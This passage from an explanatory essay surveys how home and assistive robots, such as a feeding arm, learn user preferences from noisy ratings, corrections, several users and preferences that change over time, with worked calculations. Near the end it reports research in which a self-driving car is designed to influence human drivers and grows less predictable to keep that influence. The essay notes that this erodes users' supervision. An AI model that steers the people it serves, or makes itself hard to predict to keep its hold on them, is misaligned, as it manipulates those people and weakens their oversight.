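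Other people work full time as robot teachers. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Each puppeteer operates one robot at a time, a fan-out of one, but the company hopes to recover the cost later by copying the skill to many robots.

### What remote operators can see in a home

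1X planned to start delivering its home humanoid, NEO, by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without human help, according to OODA Loop. For difficult jobs, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls NEO's body and sees the room through its cameras. In an earlier test by a newspaper reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025).

1X's chief executive told The Jerusalem Post that people who ordered NEO would have to agree to let operators look into their homes, because the company needed the data to improve the robot. Owners can decide when an operator may take control, mark areas as off limits and have the software blur people. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO's ears also light up blue while an operator has control.

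These controls give owners a real say, but blurring a person doesn't hide the medicines on the table or the state of the bedroom, and a guest may not know what the blue light means. Pooling operators also makes privacy harder to protect. Requests are answered fastest when they go to whoever is free, so dozens of strangers may see inside a home that often needs help. Assigning a few regular operators would reduce that number, but robots would wait longer for help. Control by a stranger can also affect the user's sense of agency.

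### Pooled help and personal feedback

Any trained operator can free a stuck gripper, and one correction can improve every robot that shares the policy. In the 96-robot experiment, robots also learned from one another's successes after experts stopped correcting them. The number of operators can therefore grow more slowly than the number of robots, even if queues and false alarms keep the number of operators well above the fan-out formula's prediction.

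Feedback about preferences doesn't work this way, because nobody else can answer when the user is asleep or talking to a friend. Every new robot a manufacturer sells comes with a new user who can answer for free, but that user's attention doesn't grow as their robots do more. If a home robot does 12 kinds of job, each with 10 choices that depend on taste, and needs two answers to settle each choice, it has to ask 240 questions, which would take 48 days at five a day. Someone with a feeding arm, a powered wheelchair and a cleaning robot faces the fan-out problem in their own home, with no colleague to help answer the questions.

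Remote operators can hide this problem without solving it. An operator who tidies a kitchen has to decide where the cups go, and if the owner hasn't said, the operator will probably follow their own habits. A robot that learns from many of these sessions may put cups where operators tend to put them.

Sharing data across similar users can reduce the number of questions a robot asks. Suppose 80 per cent of people similar to a new user prefer the fork to approach slowly, and the arm asks questions until its estimate for one preference reaches 95 per cent. As in the earlier example about speed, each answer matches the user's real preference 88 per cent of the time. Without shared data, the arm starts at 50 per cent and needs two matching answers. With shared data, it starts at 80 per cent for the slow approach. It then needs one answer from a user who prefers slow, which raises the estimate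 to 97 per cent, but three from a user who prefers fast. If every answer is correct, the average falls from 2 questions to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

This reduces the total number of questions by 30 per cent, but users with unusual tastes have to answer more of them, and they may be the people who find answering hardest. The reduction also depends on finding users who are similar. Two people with the same diagnosis may agree about speed but disagree about conversation. Looking for similar users separately for each choice, based on their earlier answers, would make more sense than grouping people by age or disability.

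Shared data may be more useful for deciding what to ask each user. If nearly everyone wants the arm to wait while they are chewing, it can do so from the first meal without asking, and the few who disagree can change the setting. If users split evenly over whether it should speak, it should ask each new user early.

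## Why human feedback contradicts itself and what a robot can do about it

Asking new users for feedback early doesn't help much if their second answer contradicts their first. Suppose a feeding arm stops the fork 5 centimetres from the user's mouth at breakfast, and someone presses "good". At lunch it does the same thing, and someone presses "bad". The user may have changed their mind, as people do over weeks and months, but there are at least five other explanations.

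| Cause | What happened at lunch | What the arm should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or poor control | A tremor moved the user's finger to the wrong button | Give the answer little weight |
| A shifting scale | The user liked both bites equally but was stricter at lunch | Compare the answer with the user's other ratings from lunch |
| Feedback relative to current behaviour | The arm had since tried 3 centimetres, which the user preferred, so 5 was a step back | Return to 3 centimetres |
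| A missing feature | Lunch was soup, and the user minded drips on their shirt, which the software doesn't track | Find out what it is missing |
| Several people | The user rated breakfast and a caregiver rated lunch | Keep their answers apart |

The arm's log looks the same in all five cases, so a robot that treats every contradiction as noise will sometimes discard the most useful answer it gets.

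### Errors that do not average out

The noisy-choice model attributes every contradiction to chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the model's justification to the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond the idea that people tend to choose what they value. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that this is too simple, and that models of people have to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

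The objection matters most when errors are systematic, because they add up over many answers instead of cancelling out as chance errors do. A user might want the fork to come from the right but have a weak grip that pulls the joystick left in seven pushes out of ten. With the figures from the earlier example about speed, each push to the left multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by about 7.4, and each push to the right divides them by the same amount. After ten pushes, the arm assigns a 99.97 per cent probability to the wrong side. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that a robot can't use a model to work out what people want from how they behave if the model can't explain how they behave when researchers know what they want.

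### How consistent people's ratings are

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people contradict themselves on an easy task. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot reaching for a button and pressing it. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but nobody told the workers. Three robot experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

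Workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same clip the same rating 76.3 per cent of the time. Those who used numbers gave exactly the same rating only 25.2 per cent of the time, but came within two points 77.7 per cent of the time. Someone picking numbers at random would come that close about 40 per cent of the time, so the looser test doesn't fully explain the agreement. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating also shifted noticeably between the two halves, and more than half of all workers became more generous.

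Repeated questions give a robot a way to estimate one person's reliability, the β of the noisy-choice model. If a user has a settled opinion and expresses it correctly with probability q, two answers agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 76.3 per cent gives q = 0.86, close to the 0.88 assumed in the example about speed. If another user agrees with themselves only 60 per cent of the time, q is 0.72. Starting from 50 per cent, the arm needs two matching answers from the first user to reach 95 per cent confidence, but four from the second. Estimating β keeps the arm from settling on an answer too quickly when someone often hits the wrong button. It doesn't help with systematic errors, because a joystick that always pulls left produces perfect agreement. A single β for each person also doesn't distinguish a user who is tired from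 one who is comparing two nearly identical speeds.

Yu and colleagues designed STEADY to handle shifting rating scales. It sorts one person's ratings into "good" and "bad" groups without assuming that 5 is the dividing line. It splits the first 20 ratings at that person's average. It then puts each later rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart, and gives clear-cut ratings more weight than borderline ones. If a polite user never scores a bite below 6, the software can learn that a 6 means "bad".

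The researchers trained a separate policy on each worker's ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. On a scale from −50 to 14, policies trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.12 points higher than those trained on raw numbers. The worst-performing alternative compared each rating with the average of the last 20. This adjusts for a drifting standard, but it also labels some bites "bad" in a run that the user liked. The STEADY test lasted about half an hour per person, so it shows little about how standards drift over weeks.

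### Feedback that depends on what the robot already does

People also rate the same action differently as a robot improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, each worker's dog performed either badly, passably or well. In the third, every dog took the same passable route. On a slider from −50 to 50, workers rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable, and −10.8 if it had been good.

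The researchers conclude that people rate an action much as RECAP does, by its advantage over what the learner normally does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of the learner's current behaviour there. Suppose the user values stopping the fork 15 centimetres away at 2, 5 centimetres away at 6, and 3 centimetres away at 8. If the arm nearly always stops at 15, a bite at 5 has an advantage, Q − V, of 6 − 2 = 4 and earns praise. Once the arm has learned to stop at 3, the same bite has an advantage of 6 − 8 = −2 and earns a complaint, even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

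Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f directly as the advantage:

change in policy = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A user can therefore stop praising good bites once the arm serves them reliably. An older method, TAMER, treats each rating as an example of the action's fixed reward. In one test, a trainer using TAMER gave a wheeled robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The smaller reward lowered the robot's estimate, and the robot drove off. With COACH, a trainer taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers.

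Timing is a practical weakness. To allow for reaction time, MacGlashan and colleagues credited feedback to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) needed a delay of just over a second, and warns that the right delay depends on the trainer and the task. If a user's hands respond slowly on some days and quickly on others, a fixed delay would sometimes credit their praise to the wrong movement.

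Feedback also matches advantage only loosely. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the two are equal. But a dog that repeats its usual passable route has an advantage of zero, and people gave it feedback of −18.3. They may have been telling it to try something else, which fits with what *Teaching is a Process* (2026) observes, that teachers use feedback to communicate what they want and not as a reward. COACH also changes the policy without storing a preference, so it has no conclusion for the user to check.

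### Corrections that make things worse

Taking control of a robot is harder than rating its behaviour. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with experience of steering robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. According to estimates from a separately trained policy, the person's corrective action was better than the one the robot had been about to take in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from the goal.

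These figures probably overstate how badly people steer. If a person reaches for the left side of an object when the reference policy prefers the right, the comparison counts a workable plan as a mistake. The study still undermines methods that treat every correction as expert advice, as human-gated DAgger and RECAP do. It also found that people step in after progress has stalled for a while rather than after a single bad action, so Sirius may be targeting the wrong moments when it treats the robot's last few actions before a takeover as unreliable.

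Q-OIL treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. The software adds a small bonus to the estimated value of corrective actions, so the robot tries them more often, but the task's own reward decides whether they last. A single estimate of value would cause trouble here, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier actions. If a caregiver took over whenever the fork drifted towards the user's cheek, the drift would lead to a bonus and the arm would learn to drift. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates:

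- The task estimate learns only from success.
- The optimistic estimate adds the bonus to the current action, but takes the value of everything that follows from the task estimate.

The bonus then can't spread to the moves that caused the takeover. As people intervene less, it also fades by itself.

Across simulated and real tasks, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing methods, with about 30 per cent less human effort. In the hardest test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50 per cent of trials with Q-OIL and in none with the best alternative. When the researchers simulated perfect corrections, plain imitation did about as well as Q-OIL, so the advantage comes from handling poor corrections.

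The problem is more obvious with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator in a motion-capture suit takes over a humanoid's whole body and both hands. The operator first has to match the robot's pose, and even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back. *ROVE* therefore splits each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and places a large penalty at the end of adaptation so that the fumbling isn't counted as part of a good recovery.

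They also train the robot's value estimates to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. Suppose one recovery from a near-drop takes 20 steps and another takes 100, which gives values of −20 and −100. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −60. ROVE weights errors unequally, by τ when the outcome is better than the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is worse. With τ = 0.9, the estimate v satisfies

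0.9 × (−20 − v) = 0.1 × (v + 100)

which gives v = −28. The software now expects something close to the good recovery, and marks the clumsy one as much worse than it should have been.

Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. Human-gated DAgger, which copied the same interventions, did worse than the robot's policy before any corrections.

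Both remedies need an independent test of success, so they can't tell whether a user who pushed the fork away meant to.

### Tolerating a bad push

When the correction itself is the only evidence of what the user wants, the learning rule has to cope with bad ones. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem of stability. The robot keeps an estimate θ of a preference whose true value is θ*, and each push changes the estimate by α × g, where g is the update that the robot computes from the push. If e = θ* − θ is the current error, the push reduces the error only when

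α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

The update has to move the arm's estimate roughly towards the user's true preference without overshooting it too far. Suppose the user wants the fork to stop 15 centimetres away and the arm's estimate is 20. A push that lowers the estimate by 4 centimetres leaves an error of 1 centimetre. A push three times as strong lowers it to 8, leaving an error of 7. The user then has to push back, and the corrections can continue without the estimate ever settling.

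StROL uses a neural network to add a correction term to g. Before anyone uses the robot, the software simulates people with various preferences and shaky hands, and trains the network to satisfy the inequality for as many of their pushes as possible. Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a cup past a pitcher. Compared with two earlier methods, StROL reduced the time they spent correcting the arm, and the arm ended up closer to what they had tried to teach.

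The designer has to guess in advance what people are likely to want. When the guess was wrong in simulation, StROL did no better than the earlier methods. Mehta and colleagues also warn that if the correction term, which compensates for users' mistakes, is too strong, the robot can interpret every push as a sign of an expected preference. It would then treat a user's unusual wishes as mistakes, and the user couldn't teach them to the robot at all.

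Words can show what a push was for. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads what the user says during a correction. It estimates which preferences the sentence concerns, how far each should shift, and how clearly the user put it. For each preference, the update is

new weight = old weight + σ² / (Λσ² + 1) × push + 1 / (Λσ² + 1) × words

"Push" is the change the physical correction made, and "words" is the shift the language model inferred. σ² is high when the words are vague. Λ is how firmly the robot holds its current estimate, and it is lower for preferences the sentence mentions.

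Suppose a user tells the feeding arm "keep away from my glasses", but their hand jerks the fork towards them. Let the push be −1, the words +2 and Λ = 1. With clear words (σ² = 0.1), the weight on avoiding the glasses changes by −0.09 + 1.82 = +1.73, so the arm does what the user said. With a vague "careful!" (σ² = 9), it changes by −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, so the arm follows the jerk. Similarly, in a driving simulator study with 15 non-experts, one participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the combined update kept the car from learning to approach the obstacle.

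The average error in that study was 0.46 with QuickLAP, 0.57 when the car learned from language alone and 0.58 when it learned from steering alone. In simulation, language alone had done almost as well as the combination because the simulated users named exactly what they cared about. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't explain why they wanted the change. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the language model's confidence estimates are accurate. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation, the method will override a correct physical correction. Each spoken correction also took about three to six seconds to process, and people being fed by a robot often can't speak because their mouths are full.

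### When the robot lacks the feature a person cares about

QuickLAP can only adjust preferences that the software already represents. If the software has no measure of distance from a user's breathing tube, it will treat a push away from the tube as a preference about something else, such as height.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) lets the robot detect this. The robot estimates the preference and β together. If β is low for every preference it can represent, none of them explains what the person is doing.

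Suppose the arm tracks only the fork's height, and the user steers it around the tube four times, which happens to move it up, down, up and down. A reliable user (β = 2) who wanted the fork either high or low would produce this pattern with probability 0.88² × 0.12² = 0.011. If the pushes had nothing to do with height (β = 0), the probability would be 0.5⁴ = 0.063. If the arm initially treated both explanations as equally likely, it would now assign the second a probability of 85 per cent. It should therefore keep its estimate of the user's preferred height unchanged and ask what the pushes were for.

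In one experiment, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a cup. When they avoided a laptop, which the robot tracked, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot didn't track, confidence was low for every explanation. In a later study, another 12 people corrected a moving arm. Estimating β made no difference to how well the robot learned if it already tracked the relevant feature. If it didn't, estimating β reduced the error, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes.

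The method fails when a known feature fits the user's feedback by coincidence. From another starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop mattered. The method can also mistake poor control for a missing feature, since a user with a strong tremor who does care about height could produce the same up-down pattern. This was one of the two methods that StROL outperformed. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that ignores everything it can't explain may learn nothing from a very unsteady teacher.

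A robot that suspects a gap can ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests a demonstration that covers it. These requests recovered people's preferences better than random ones did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of diagnosis to choose comparisons instead, which suits people who find demonstrating hard.

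A spoken correction can also supply the feature itself. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding distance from the laptop as a feature, widening it to cover all electronics, and dropping features that no longer matter. In simple navigation tests, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when one was missing, but 0.59 when the robot needed to widen one it already had. The language model could still widen a feature too far. For example, a user who wants the fork kept away from a sore on one cheek may not want it kept away from their whole face.

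### Three people with no common ranking

The remaining contradictions come from different people, each of whom may be consistent. For example, a feeding arm could offer the next bite when the user signals ("signal"), as soon as their mouth is empty ("quick"), or always after 30 seconds ("pause"). The user wants control and hates sitting idle. Their spouse wants a lively meal and thinks signalling is tiring. The therapist worries about choking.

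| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Signal | Quick | Pause |
| Spouse | Quick | Pause | Signal |
| Therapist | Pause | Signal | Quick |

The user and the therapist prefer signal to quick. The user and the spouse prefer quick to pause. The spouse and the therapist prefer pause to signal. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all three, and whichever option the arm adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

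If the arm holds a vote on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with signal against quick leads to pause, starting with quick against pause leads to signal, and starting with pause against signal leads to quick. Pooling everyone's answers in one noisy-choice model doesn't solve the problem either, because each option wins half its comparisons and the model gives all three the same value. This implies that the choice doesn't matter, even though everyone has a firm opinion.

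Averaging scores breaks the cycle by using the strength of people's preferences. Suppose the user scores signal, quick and pause 9, 4 and 1 out of 10, the spouse scores them 4, 6 and 5, and the therapist 4, 2 and 8. Signal wins with 17 points, against 12 for quick and 14 for pause. But if the therapist keeps the same ranking and uses more of the scale, giving 1, 0 and 10, pause beats signal by 16 points to 14. The result depends on whether one person's 8 means the same as another's, and a study by Yu and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that it does. The average worker's pattern of numerical ratings differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the others who had watched the same clips.

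Keeping a separate user model for each person avoids such comparisons and suits a care home where residents take turns with one arm. As a compromise for large groups, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes clustering people with similar preferences and learning one representative reward for each cluster. Neither approach settles a dispute during a single meal about when to offer the next bite, because the arm can choose only one time.

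Negotiation makes the conflict explicit. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, represent each option and each reason for or against it as an argument with a starting score τ between 0 and 1. The software adds the strengths of an option's supporting arguments, subtracts those of the opposing ones, and calls the result E. The option's final strength is

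τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive
τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Signal and pause both start at 0.5. The user's wish for control (0.8) supports signal and the spouse's worry about tiredness (0.4) counts against it, so E = 0.4 and signal's strength is 0.57. The therapist's concern about choking (0.9) supports pause and the user's boredom (0.6) counts against it, so E = 0.3 and pause's strength is 0.54. Signal is stronger, so the arm waits for a signal. Then the user coughs, which adds an argument of 0.7 for pausing and raises pause's E to 1 and its strength to 0.75. The arm switches to pausing without any retraining, and everyone can see why it switched.

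Civit and colleagues analyzed a similar conflict between a caregiver and the person in their care during a frailty assessment. They show that the starting scores can change the outcome, so whoever sets them has much of the power. Negotiation between users is also at an early stage. A majority cycle needs at least three users, but *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) notes that an earlier system, which decided whose ethical preferences came first when people needed the same lift, could handle only two.

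Giving everyone an equal vote may be the wrong rule for someone's own meal. If the therapist rules out quick as unsafe, the two people who aren't eating outvote the user and choose pause over waiting for the user's signal. If the therapist instead sets the limits and the user chooses within them, the arm waits for the signal.

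## How preferences change and whether a robot can stop asking

A robot arm that learned in March to bring the fork slowly may be wrong to do so by June, even if every answer it received in March was correct. People's preferences change in at least four ways.

A user's needs or health may change. For example, a new medicine can make swallowing harder, so a user who liked fast bites now needs slow ones. The user's old answers then reflect their earlier condition.

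The user may still be finding out what they like. Someone who has never eaten with a robot's help has no settled view on how close to their mouth the fork should stop, so their first answers are partly guesses.

The user may adapt to the robot. If a feeding arm always stops a little short, they may learn to lean forward. They still want the fork closer, but an arm that learns from their behaviour could treat leaning as their preference.

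The robot may also change what the user wants. A user who loves hot sauce but gets plain food for months may lose the taste for hot sauce. They would then ask for plain food because they prefer it.

### A model that allows for a change of mind

The arm described earlier asks once per session whether the fork should approach slowly or fast, and the user's answer matches their real preference 88 per cent of the time. If the user answers "slow" three times and then "fast" twice, a model that assumes a fixed preference still gives "prefers slow" a probability of 0.88, because the two "fast" answers cancel two of the "slow" ones.

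A switching model adds one step. Before each session after the first, it allows for a chance h that the preference has flipped since the last one. If p is the probability of "prefers slow" after the last answer, the new starting point is

(1 − h) × p + h × (1 − p)

Bayes' rule then takes account of the new answer as before. With h = 0.10, the two models diverge as soon as the answers change:

| Answer | Fixed preference | 10% chance of a switch |
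|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Slow | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Slow | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Fast | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Fast | 0.88 | 0.12 |

After five answers, the switching model recommends driving fast and the fixed model still recommends driving slowly. The switching model also handles the user who said "slow" ten times in March and "fast" ten times in April, ending at 0.02 where the fixed model ended at 0.50.

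The drawback is that accidental answers shift the estimate more. If the first "fast" was a slip of the finger, that slip alone lowered the switching model's estimate from 0.98 to 0.51. With h = 0.01, the estimate would drop only to 0.91, but the model would respond more slowly to a real change. The estimate would still be 0.54 after two "fast" answers and would take a third to reach 0.14.

A robot can estimate the drift rate h by comparing answers given different lengths of time apart. Slips make answers disagree equally often whatever the gap between them, whereas drift makes distant answers disagree more. With no drift, two answers from this user disagree 21 per cent of the time. With h = 0.10, they disagree 27 per cent of the time if they come from neighbouring sessions and 50 per cent of the time if they are 20 sessions apart. A robot that compares only neighbouring answers will therefore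 struggle to tell drift from slips.

### How long a robot can stay silent

If the arm doesn't ask, it gets no new answer and only the switching step applies. Subtracting one half from each side of that step gives

p₁ − 0.5 = (1 − 2h)(p₀ − 0.5)

Each silent session shrinks the distance from one half by the same factor, so after n of them

pₙ − 0.5 = (1 − 2h)ⁿ (p₀ − 0.5)

Suppose the arm starts at 0.98 and asks again once its estimate falls below 0.80. This threshold fits the ask-or-act rule if the wrong speed is five times as bad as a question. With h = 0.10, the estimate is 0.81 after two silent sessions and 0.75 after three, so the arm asks about every third session. With h = 0.01, it asks about every 24th session, and with h = 0, it never asks again. So without other evidence, an arm that follows this model can stop asking permanently only if it assumes that its user's preference will never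 change.

The calculation assumes there are two options, the user is equally likely to switch in either direction, h is constant and each round of questions restores the estimate to 0.98. One matching answer restores it only to about 0.96, so an arm that asked a single question each time would soon be asking every second session, or every 22nd with h = 0.01. The arm can go longer without asking if switching is more likely in one direction. If a disease makes users ten times as likely to switch from fast to slow as from slow to fast, the estimate drifts towards 0.91 instead of 0.50. In that case, an arm that starts at "slow" never asks, which suits most of these users but not the few who recover.

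Passive observation can also reduce the need for questions. For example, a user who wants the fork to move slowly might complain about a slow approach in 5 per cent of sessions, and one who wants it fast might complain in 30 per cent. A session without complaints is then weak evidence for "slow", because it is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36 times as likely with the first user. With h = 0.10, the arm can now go seven sessions without complaints before asking, instead of three. With h = 0.01, its estimated probability of "slow" settles at about 0.97, and it doesn't need to ask as long as there are no complaints.

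This works only if users still complain when something is wrong. If a user stops complaining, the estimate stays high despite the problem, as it did when the hot-sauce lover ate plain food.

### How often preferences change

Everyday preferences can change a lot within two weeks. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. The researchers had complete ratings for 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. For 17.5 per cent of them, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

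That figure counts groups of preferences around a planned event, while h describes one preference between two meals, so the figure can't be used as a value for h. Some of the movement may also come from inconsistent rating. But the figure suggests that a constant h poorly describes people whose preferences change in clusters after an event. A robot could therefore ask less in ordinary weeks and more after an event. If a hospital stay has a 20 per cent chance of reversing a preference, an estimate of 0.98 falls to 0.79 at once, and the arm should ask at the first meal back home.

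The robot also has to recognise that the event matters. Li and colleagues gave 25 AI models six months of conversations with simulated users, who mentioned events in their lives without saying which preferences had changed. The models then chose among five replies. All 25 did worst on preferences that had changed, and when they were wrong, they chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of all questions correctly, but the researchers had filtered the questions to be hard. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Asking a question that gets the user to state the change may therefore help more than giving the robot a longer memory.

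A test of this ability also needs users whose preferences stay the same. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) varies whether simulated users signal a change openly, only hint at it or give no sign, and keeps preferences fixed for about a tenth of them. Without that group, an assistant that revised its user model at the slightest hint might appear to perform very well.

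### Users who are still learning what they like

A switching model treats a new answer as either a mistake or a change in preference, but a new user may instead have learned more about what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case as a repeated choice. In each round, the person requests an option based on how earlier ones turned out, and the robot either carries out the request or substitutes another option. The person then experiences the result, but the robot sees only the requests and never learns directly how much the person liked it.

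Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and its user can settle permanently on a worse option when both are cautious. Suppose the user tries a fork that stops 5 centimetres away, finds it acceptable and asks for it again, while the arm always provides whatever the user has requested most. They never try 3 centimetres, which the user would have liked better, and each repeated request makes an ordinary preference model more certain that 5 centimetres is best. Chan and colleagues also prove that the robot can avoid this by usually providing the most requested option but occasionally trying every option, less and less often over time. This works if the person requests whatever has turned out best so far more often than anything else.

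They then simulated 50 rounds with four options, each of which turned out well or badly by chance. One simulated person requested the option that had done best so far 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot trained to expect this way of learning gave that person an average of 2.13 more good outcomes than they got alone, while a robot that assumed the person already knew their own preferences gave them 3.95 fewer. Help based on that false assumption was worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner.

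The easiest learner to help was one who repeated an option after a good result and switched after a bad one. This strategy works poorly for someone acting alone, but the robot can tell from each new request whether the last result was good. So a robot may learn more from a user who reacts plainly to every bite than from one who quietly works out the best setting.

No people took part, and a robot that models someone's learning incorrectly could still do harm. The theory also assumes that a person's tastes stay fixed while they learn what those tastes are, which is why the robot can experiment less and less often. If tastes change too, an option that failed once may succeed a few months later, so the robot has to keep trying alternatives. A feeding arm should probably offer these alternatives ("Shall we try stopping closer today?") instead of quietly replacing what the user asked for.

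### Noticing a change from corrections

People also reveal changes when they correct a robot. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt conformal prediction to experts who change how they do a task. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around each action the robot plans, and the robot asks for help when the range becomes too wide. Whenever the expert shows the robot an action, the software updates the width q of that range:

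new q = q + (γ / f) × (miss − α)

"Miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. α is the acceptable share of misses, γ sets the size of the steps, and f is the chance of getting feedback at that moment. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 centimetres and f = 0.2, a miss widens the range by 0.45 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.05. The widening and narrowing cancel out when one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by f gives each piece of feedback more weight when feedback is rare.

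A simulation compared ConformalDAgger with a method that relied on disagreement between copies of the robot's policy to decide when to ask for help. The robot learned to carry a cup to the place its expert preferred, and the expert then switched to another place. Before the switch, the expert was in control about 20 per cent of the time. In the episode with the switch, this rose to about 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30 per cent with the other method, and the extra feedback helped the robot learn the new goal faster. When the goal moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than the other method only at the middle step, so gradual drift was harder to catch. When the expert's goal never changed, the two methods asked about equally often.

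Zhao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke. The operator then switched to a zigzag. Using ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for more help, and after retraining its zigzag was more distinct than those produced with two competing methods.

The method depends on people continuing to give feedback. Without it, the range stays the same indefinitely, whereas the switching model becomes less certain with every session. The researchers set up these experiments so that feedback came 20 per cent of the time even if the robot didn't ask. A feeding arm whose user had stopped correcting it would need both methods, one to respond to surprising corrections and one to increase the robot's uncertainty when there are none.

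### Users who adapt to the robot

A change in behaviour doesn't always mean a change in preference. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share simulated roads with a self-driving car that tried to slow them down. The car predicted that drivers would always respond to its moves in the way that was best for their own score, for example by yielding when the car pulled in front. Forty-five people chose their responses online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

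The car slowed people at first, but they learned to ignore or avoid it. By the end, online participants were passing it more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. In all three settings, the drivers with steering wheels got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised beforehand until they scored like experts, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change.

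The drivers' goal stayed the same throughout, since they earned points for making progress without crashing, but they had learned what the car would do. A robot inferring their preferences might have wrongly concluded from their driving that they had become impatient. A feeding arm could make the same mistake with a user who has learned to lean forward. Briefly changing the robot's behaviour is one way to check. If the arm stops closer for a few bites and the user no longer leans, they were adapting to where the arm stopped.

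Sagheb and colleagues then gave the car a model of how people's responses change over time. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car, 60 times each. The version with the new model still slowed drivers at the end, when the other two had lost much of their effect. Participants rated it less predictable and said they changed their driving more because of it. In a separate test with 11 people and 25 encounters per method, a drone that varied when it gave way had to back off less often than a predictable one.

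These results show that a fixed model of a person can stop working within a few dozen encounters. They also show that a better model of human adaptation gives a robot more power over people, since the researchers count influence as success when it raises the robot's reward. Users need to be able to predict a care robot in order to supervise it, so a robot that became less predictable to keep its influence would undermine their supervision.

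### Which version of the user to serve

Once a robot can change what people want, asking them what they want is no longer enough to judge whether it has served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier preference or her present one, and a more accurate user model wouldn't determine which it should choose.

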